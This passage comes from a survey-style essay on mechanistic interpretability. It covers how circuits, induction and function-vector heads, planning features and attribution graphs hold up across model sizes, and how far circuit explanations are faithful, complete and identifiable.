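Each step's score is the drop in logit difference from ablating the identified heads, divided by the drop from ablating everything that could contribute. Drops of 1.2 and 2.0, for example, give a score of 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed steady through training and were also high in larger models.

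The circuits didn't match exactly across models. Larger models used a kind of head that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. Some heads that suppress repeated names helped Pythia find the right answer, whereas such heads made it less likely in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A researcher could therefore apply the algorithm found in one model to another, but would have to identify the heads again.

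This is good evidence for the circuits view, but only for easy tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and all but the weakest model learned them about equally well. They think it quite possible that harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve, would show a different pattern.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give some reason to agree. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. On IOI, a Qwen model and its retrained version shared about 320 of their 1,000 most important connections. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, they shared about 16, even though the comparison used only puzzles that both versions solved.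 The important connections for Countdown had also moved to much earlier layers. The second pair of models showed a similar move, but the number of shared connections differed less between the two tasks. Retraining, not size, caused these changes, but they suggest that a stable IOI circuit is a poor guide to what happens on harder tasks.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Researchers first found induction heads in small models and expected them to do the same job in large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how these heads continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" holds a record that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the induction head, which is in a later layer,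 looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "sat" and raises that word's logit. The later head needs the earlier one's output, so a single-layer model can't do this. The mechanism works for any tokens, including random ones.

Olsson and colleagues found that models with more than one layer acquired induction heads in a short period early in training, just as they became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Architecture changes that shifted one of these events also shifted the other. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced the benefit of earlier text. The researchers proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning (learning from the prompt without changing the weights) in models of every size. Their evidence for large models was mainly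 correlational. Many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, and they argued that the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

The circuits view depends on inferring how large models work from mechanisms found in small ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this inference on few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In few-shot learning, a model works out a task from a few examples, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already offered a rival to the induction-head explanation, in which certain heads carry a compact representation of the task. Adding the average output of these heads to a run with no useful examples often makes the model do the task anyway. Some, but not all, of these function-vector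 heads are also induction heads.

To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over proper prompts:

function-vector score = model's score for the right answer with the head replaced − its score without the replacement

If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.20, for example, the head scores 0.15.

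The top 2% of heads by this measure were mostly different from the top 2% of induction heads, and the two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models. But function-vector heads typically also had higher induction scores than about 90% of heads, so earlier researchers who ablated induction heads had probably removed some function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by ablating one kind while keeping the strongest heads of the other intact. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still hurt it badly. This gap widened as models grew. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had similar effects.

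The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. In the earlier one, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. By that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Researchers had been using the term "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different heads.

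Induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the researchers never saw the reverse. They suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. They haven't tested this by removing induction heads during training, and their hypothesis doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

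So the explanation from small models was correct, and large models do have induction heads. But someone who had studied only the 70-million-parameter model would have greatly overestimated how much a large model needs them for few-shot learning. The function-vector explanation that replaced it is less complete. Researchers know step by step how an induction head finds its token, but the function-vector results show only which heads carry information about the task, not how those heads derive it from the examples.

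### Planning a rhyme

Few-shot learning improves with size, but small models can do some of it. Planning is a better test because there is evidence that the smallest models can't do it at all, at least on some tasks.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, although it writes one token at a time and could leave the rhyme until the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two. When the researchers suppressed those features and strengthened one for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green", but only if they intervened at the line break. The planned word also affected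 the words leading up to it. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their tools had missed the features. They also studied just one model, so they couldn't say whether smaller models also plan.

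### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied that question in the open Qwen-3 models. They say a model is planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a word causes it to write that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

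They require causal evidence of planning because a future word can be predictable without being planned. In one experiment, they trained a probe to predict from a model's activity which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probe did fairly well on some models. But when they copied in the activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

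Their main task needs very little planning. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore separately measured recall, which is how often the model chose "an" when it was needed.

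| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Features for the planned word, when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Zero: always predicts "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Many in both cases |

A second task shows that small models can fail even when they can work out the answer. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is", since one dog remains. The smallest models chose "are" but still got the number right, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They didn't use the result of the subtraction in time to choose the verb.

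Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs, which are always incomplete, to trace how the 14-billion-parameter model chooses between "a" and "an". Features for "accountant" activate other features that raise the logit of "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed to choose it. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help, and neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a".

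To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planning features must work largely through the intermediate ones.

This is the closest anyone has come to explaining an emergent capability in the way the circuits view suggests. The 14-billion-parameter model does something the smallest models never do, and the planning features responsible can be identified. Mid-sized models have the same features but don't activate them reliably, and boosting those features supplies much of the missing capability. The study doesn't explain why the two smallest models have so few planning features, or why the mid-sized ones don't reliably activate theirs.

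The pattern also varied by task. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, recall of "la" never rose above 60%, and planning features were scarce. Training mattered as well as size. Before instruction tuning, the Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing "an" but never reached high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. If they are right, "planning" refers to several mechanisms that appear at different model sizes.

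### Do small models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without the kind of planning seen in Claude. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", but showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. As the line neared its end, features that detect this made the model attend back to "stayed", retrieve its sound and find a matching word.

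The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted features for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The earlier words of the second line often changed too. To test for backward planning, where those words change to prepare for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line again while still steering it. The model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the altered one, so they found little backward planning. The larger models did seem to use a few features to plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

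In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some also from the Qwen-3 family, and reached a different conclusion. They steered with a direction computed from lines with two different rhymes, rather than with sparse features, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

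To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and the line before it, and had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer required a rhyme. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan in this way.

That test is easier to pass. A line could pass by making the right rhyme only slightly more likely, and might do so partly because of its subject, since a line about birds may well end in "sing" without any plan. The steered lines are better evidence because they start from the same first line. But Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could have hidden any effect of the words before it. The results are compatible if small models plan weakly and larger ones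 plan more reliably. The model size at which planning seems to begin depends partly on how much planning a test requires, as with scoring rules for benchmarks.

It is harder to say why Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan whole lines and Qwen-3 14B mostly didn't. The models differ in training as well as size, and the evidence for Claude is a few persuasive examples. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after it has run out of easier ways to lower its loss.

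### What extra size provides

Larger models may gain parts that smaller ones don't have room for. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for such parts across ten Pythia models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the largest model's activity while it processed 26,074 exam questions, and kept the features that had reliable labels, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". They then rotated each smaller model's activity to line up with the largest model's and counted how many of the same features became active. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of them. At 410 million, the share rose to about 95%.

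The method may exaggerate how suddenly this knowledge appears. The features come from the largest model, so a small model could represent physics in its own way and still score zero. The rotation also worked less well for small models. By one measure, the match was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, the size at which the features appeared. By another measure, it was above 0.9 at every size. Sawmya and colleagues call their work mainly descriptive and don't claim to know what caused the jump.

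Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose a cause. They began with simple networks that had to learn 32 tasks at once, some much rarer than others. Each task has several features, and they proved that the best possible network of a given width keeps those with the highest utility:

utility of a feature = how often its task occurs × how much the feature contributes to the task

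Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network with room for only four features will therefore use them all for the common task, even though it could easily represent the rare one, while a network with room for five will also learn the rare task's best feature.

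During training, the researchers also withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then gave the network many examples of it at once. Narrow networks learned something from each batch, but updates for the common tasks soon overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so the networks kept some of what they had learned about the rare task and built on it the next time.

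To check this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. One was to compare random tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The rarer a task, the larger a model had to be to learn it. Spacing out the examples made learning worse, even when the total number stayed the same. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often affected the neurons that the comparison task needed. In the billion-parameter model, they had almost no such effect.

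Huang and colleagues found that language models that learned modular addition had periodic features like those Nanda and colleagues found in a small one-layer transformer, and larger models had more of them. So at least some parts of the small network also appear in language models trained mostly on ordinary text. But Huang and colleagues added the task to the training data themselves, and a tiny network can learn it on its own.

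Their theory would explain why a small model can lack an ability whose mechanism doesn't require a large model. It also implies that developers could sometimes give a small model the ability by adding more examples to its training data. The researchers present the theory as one explanation among several, since some tasks may need more capacity than a small model has, and larger models also learn more from the same amount of data. Nobody has tested whether this kind of interference keeps Qwen-3's smaller models from planning.

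### Predicting an ability from its precursors

Huang and colleagues could calculate in advance how wide their simple networks had to be to learn a given rare feature, because they had set the frequency of every task and knew which features each one needed. Researchers usually know neither the frequency nor the required features for a natural ability. Even counting how often a task occurs in training text is difficult, because the same task can appear in many forms.

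Hanna and Ameisen, like the researchers who tracked modular addition, knew what to look for because they already had a model that succeeded. A researcher who had only the 4-billion-parameter model could have found the same weak circuit and reasonably guessed that a larger model would choose "an" more often. But the researcher could not have told from the circuit how much larger the model would have to be, or that the same family would do worse at choosing between "el" and "la".

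Precursors in small models can also suggest the wrong mechanism for large ones. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, and their effects there didn't show which would matter more at 7 billion parameters. Researchers might predict better by measuring how each mechanism's contribution changes across several model sizes and extrapolating, but they would first have to identify the mechanism that eventually matters most.

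## How much of a behaviour does a circuit account for?

The IOI circuit explains something a small model can do. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used the same methods to study an ability that appeared only at scale. It traced how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The circuit matched the model well on the questions tested but explained only part of the ability.

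### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. The researchers scored three sizes of Chinchilla on whether the model chose the letter of the right answer and, separately, on whether it preferred the text of the right answer.

| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
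| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the middle model had learned some of the answers but couldn't turn them into letters. It also failed at questions that required no knowledge, only finding which of four options matched a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it is hard to learn. That would fit Huang and colleagues' later theory about rare tasks.

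Since a transformer adds its components' outputs together, the researchers could measure how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then ran the model on one question while copying in those 45 components' activity from a run on another question. This was usually enough to make the model give the other question's answer.

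Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads that they call correct-letter heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the label of the right option and copy that letter to the output. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each earlier position, called a key. In the correct-letter heads, the researchers reduced the part of these lists that varied between questions to three numbers, with no loss of performance. The keys for A, B, C and D then formed four separate clusters, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching cluster.

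This suggested that the heads look for the Nth item in a list. If so, they should work with any labels. Neither changing the punctuation between the options nor removing the prompt's opening sentence made a significant difference. But when the researchers replaced ABCD with random capitals, such as OEBP, the three-number version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used 1234, the correct-letter heads hardly seemed to contribute, and Chinchilla itself did badly.

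Hendrycks's objection that this circuit fails when the format changes therefore holds only for changes to the labels. The result with numbers also shows that Chinchilla's ability was narrower than "answering multiple-choice questions" suggests.

The circuit covers only the last part of the process, in which Chinchilla turns an answer into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues did not try to explain how the model identifies the right answer. They also used six topics on which it did particularly well.

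### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph can cover more of the route from prompt to answer, but it often doesn't explain much. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are all successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

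Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, are one reason a circuit accounts for only part of a behaviour. A researcher who traces an influence back to an error node can't trace it any further. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters. Haiku refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal.

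The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error nodes. In a pair of graphs for the same prompt, presented as representative, the score was 0.37 with ordinary transcoders and 0.61 with cross-layer ones. A more lenient score, which also counts partly explained nodes, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. Researchers then discard most of the nodes to make a graph readable, which loses more of the explanation.

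The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, the features that lead it to say it can't answer a question are active by default, and other features suppress them when it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but those features wouldn't appear in the graph.

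Attention leaves another gap in the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph linked the "B" in the prompt to the "B" in the answer. As in the "Aunt Sally" example, it didn't show why the model had attended there. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues traced the attention and found that certain heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. They could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. But they couldn't fully explain how the model computes these features, because error nodes hid some of the inputs. As with Chinchilla, they could explain how the model selects a letter better than how it determines the right answer.

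### Testing a circuit on the model's mistakes

Faithfulness scores usually average over many prompts, and on most of these the model is right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured two kinds of agreement separately:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

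One study tested the original IOI circuit and three circuits found by automated methods, replacing the activity of everything outside each circuit with its average. Edge Pruning, one of these methods, learns which connections it can remove.

| Circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
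| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| A form of edge attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Even the largest circuit, with about a fifth of the model's connections, failed to reproduce more than half of the model's errors. This barely showed in the averages because GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Across all the prompts, the original circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time. But a program that always gave the right name would agree 99.1% of the time, even if it worked nothing like GPT-2 small.

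A circuit that reproduces only a model's correct answers may describe a way to do the task rather than the way this model does it, because many different mechanisms would give the same answers. The model's particular mistakes are better evidence of how it works. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model makes a mistake, the circuit must have left out whatever caused the mistake.

A circuit can fail to reproduce a model's errors even when those errors are common. Researchers searched for a circuit in Gemma 2 2B using examples from a set of difficult science questions, and the model got 38% of those examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on test questions, but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

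Some of the gap exists because models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small difference between circuit and model can change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with the model on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors, which suggests that the circuit was bad at close decisions whether the model was right or wrong. The gaps remained for IOI, where the original circuit reproduced 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of wrong ones on equally close prompts.

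To find what the IOI circuit had left out, the researchers then added attention heads at particular positions in the sentence until the circuit reproduced many more of the errors. With 63 additions, error agreement on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding similar heads at random raised error agreement to 41.3% at most.

Some of the additions carried information about the object in the sentence. GPT-2 small wrongly continues "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". When the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with what it would have been for "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The find-the-names algorithm gives no reason to expect this, because the object should have no bearing on who receives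 it. The heads that normally suppress the repeated name were less effective for some objects.

Zhang and colleagues present matching a model's errors as a necessary test of a circuit, not as proof that the circuit is right. The test is especially useful for emergent capabilities, because a model that is only beginning to gain an ability gets most answers wrong. A circuit that matched only the model's correct answers would leave most of its behaviour unexplained.

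### Components that take over after an ablation

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example of self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for an ablated component:

self-repair = expected drop in the logit − observed drop

Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.4. Other components have made up the remaining 0.6. A method that ranks heads by the observed drop will therefore underrate this head and miss the components that compensated for its loss.

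*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways the IOI circuit self-repairs after its name movers are ablated. Name movers normally reduce how much backup heads attend to the right name, so without them the backups attend to it more and copy it to the output. The heads that make the right name less likely also attend to it less, so they suppress it less. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

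*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows one of the backup heads. In the intact model, the head already attends to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. With the main name movers removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head still adds almost nothing.

Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families, though the repair is seldom complete. Kamath and colleagues probably encountered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating "Sally" after "Aunt", they had to alter about 3–10% of its attention heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

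It is less clear whether an explanation should include the backups. A head that adds 0.07 explains little of what the model normally does, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that its reaction may be an artefact of the ablation. But leaving the backups out will lead to bad predictions about what happens when someone tries to remove a capability by disabling the parts responsible.

### Addition by many rules of thumb

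Other behaviours may not have one central algorithm. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied added every pair of numbers by rotation, but Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers using a collection of narrower rules. Some of its features promote answers that end in 5, others promote answers around 50, and others act like entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Given 36 + 19, a rule for the last digit and a rule for the approximate size could together pick out 55. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar rules in other language models and called them a "bag of heuristics".

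A circuit derived from a few sums contains only the rules that apply to those sums. Combining many such circuits covers more sums, but it produces a longer list of rules rather than a general method. A model can also use different parts to check a sum than to calculate one. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23, they found no clear sign that it worked out the answer first. Some attention heads responded when the numbers were consistent, and others when they weren't. The same heads helped the model judge whether a banana is yellow.

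The rules in Haiku do have some structure. Ameisen and colleagues found that simple rules feed into more precise ones, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses the same features to add in very different contexts. So an explanation in terms of rules could be complete, but it would be long and easy to get wrong. Because the researchers could test every feature on every sum, they discovered that they had mislabelled some. For example, they had labelled a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for answers ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

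### Reasoning over many tokens

A circuit normally describes one forward pass, which produces one token. A model reasoning at length may write thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for later ones. An attribution graph for the final answer might show only that the model copied a number it had written three lines earlier. To find out where that number came from, a researcher would need another graph, and probably several more for earlier tokens. Graphing every token of a 2,000-token answer, at 100 nodes per graph, would produce 200,000 nodes.

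*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tackles a simpler version of the problem, finding which parts of a prompt mattered to the answer. Earlier methods scored the prompt's influence on each token the model wrote and added up the scores, as if every token had contributed equally to the result. The paper argues that this gives incomplete and misleading explanations. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of how the prompt and the model's earlier tokens influence each new token. The graph is also called an attribution graph, but its nodes are tokens, not features inside the model.

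Suppose a model has to work out how many pens are left if someone has 3 boxes of 4 and gives away 5. It writes "12" and then "7". If the "7" depends equally on the "12" and the "5", and the "12" depends equally on the "3" and the "4", then following the influence back gives

influence of "3" on the answer = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The "4" also gets 0.25, and the "5" gets 0.5. A method that stopped at the "12" would miss two of the three numbers in the question.

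*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, from 2026, introduces FlashTrace, which does this kind of tracing over 130 times faster than previous methods and reduces some computations from hours to seconds. It analyses a whole span of words at once and then works back through the reasoning to the prompt.

Neither method explains the model's internals. Both could show that the answer depended on the "3" and the "4", but not how the model multiplied them. Researchers could use these methods to choose which of the 2,000 tokens to trace circuits for, then combine those few circuits with the record of what the model wrote. For an ability that depends on long reasoning, such as solving a hard mathematical problem, the main question may then be how the model computes what to write next at a few important points.

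### Is a partial explanation good enough?

Lindsey and colleagues treat their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. A partial explanation is enough for that. If changing a few features makes a model rewrite a line of verse to fit a new rhyme, the model was planning, even if the rest of its computation is unexplained. But a partial explanation isn't enough to rule out a hidden goal, because the goal could be in the part that hasn't been explained.

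Higher coverage also doesn't always mean better understanding. Many features active on a prompt do something obvious. When Haiku adds two numbers, for instance, some features represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, and others make the model likely to answer with a number. A graph could account for most of the influence on the output through features like these and still not explain why the model answered 55 rather than 54. Conversely, a circuit might cover very little of the model's activity but include the step that smaller models can't do. In Chinchilla, that step was finding the right letter, and the correct-letter heads explain a good part of it.

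Researchers can at least measure coverage better than they could in 2023. They can now report error agreement as well as faithfulness. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) also introduces a quick way to find a subgraph of a chosen size that approximates a model's full output, which makes it easier to see how much of the model an explanation needs.

Coverage is also improving, though unevenly. Cross-layer transcoders raised the replacement score, but Ameisen and colleagues found that adding more features gave diminishing returns. Kamath and colleagues explained attention patterns that the first graphs had left out. Even so, the more recent paper *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from the premise that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. It introduces a method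 that breaks the comparison between queries and keys into a few readable parts.

Models are also changing while the tools improve. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Most of the attribution-graph results described here concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

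## Can one network support several correct explanations?

A circuit might reproduce every answer a language model gives, including its mistakes, and still not be the only circuit that does. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. The idea comes from statistics, where a statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so the firmest results come from mathematical proofs and from networks small enough to search exhaustively.

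*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses two strategies for such searches. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. In the algorithm-first strategy, they propose an algorithm and then look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps. Two explanations of the same behaviour, found by the same strategy, conflict if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

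### Every circuit in a tiny network

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

Next, they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that takes its inputs from the gates before it. They accepted a reading if it agreed with the neurons' activity on all the test data. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

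It's possible to check two such readings by hand. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, along with the cut-off above which each neuron counts as "on". The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer (call them a and b) and two in the second (c and d). The cut-offs imply that their activity is ordered like this:

| Neuron | Both inputs 0 | Exactly one input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
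|---|---|---|---|
| a | High | Middle | Low |
| b | High | Middle | Low |
| c | Middle | Low | High |
| d | Middle | High | Low |
| Output | Off | On | Off |

A logic gate is either on or off, but these neurons have three levels of activity, so someone has to decide whether "middle" counts as on. If it does, neuron a is on unless both inputs are 1. If it doesn't, a is on only when both inputs are 0. The same choice has to be made for neuron b.

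In one reading, a means "not both 1" and b means "both 0". Neuron c is on if a is off or b is on, which happens when the inputs match, and the output reverses c:

XOR = NOT (both 1 OR both 0)

In another reading, a means "both 0" and b means "not both 1". Neuron d is on if b is on and a is off, which happens when exactly one input is 1, and the output copies d:

XOR = (not both 1) AND NOT (both 0)

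Both readings fit the activity on all four inputs. But they swap the roles of a and b, and the output takes its value from c in one reading and from d in the other.

Not all of the 24 readings differ this much. Some assign different gates to the same neuron, but those gates would give different outputs only for a combination of a and b that never occurs. The huge totals therefore overstate the number of distinct ideas about how the network works, though there is clearly more than one.

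### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Changing d might show which of these two readings is correct. If the output depends only on c, it should stay the same. The circuit-first strategy doesn't require this check, but the algorithm-first strategy depends on interventions like it.

The theory behind it is causal abstraction, which holds that a simple algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers pair each intermediate variable in the algorithm with some part of the network. They then use activation patching to copy that part's activity from a run on one input, called the source, into a run on another, called the base. They do the same with the variable in the algorithm and compare the results:

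interchange-intervention accuracy = share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output

Suppose the algorithm first computes two values: u, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and v, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. It then outputs u AND v. With base (0, 0), u is 0 and v is 1, so the output is 0. With source (1, 0), u is 1. Copying that value of u into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1. If researchers have found the right neuron for u, copying its activity from the source run should also make the network output 1, even though its inputs are still (0, 0). There are 16 possible pairs of base and source, so a network that matched the algorithm on 12 of them would score 0.75.

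Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on their first XOR network. They found that 159 pairings of variables with neurons scored a perfect 1, including at least one for each algorithm. On the second network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. Two of those four differ only in whether high activity in a neuron means "yes" or "no", so the conflict between them is largely a matter of labelling. But each of the four formulas also fitted in more than one place in the network.

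### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations when they increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

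The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. Up to four gates, each additional gate significantly reduced the number of explanations per gate, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. They found no significant change beyond four.

Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a lower error made little difference. The researchers even found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance.

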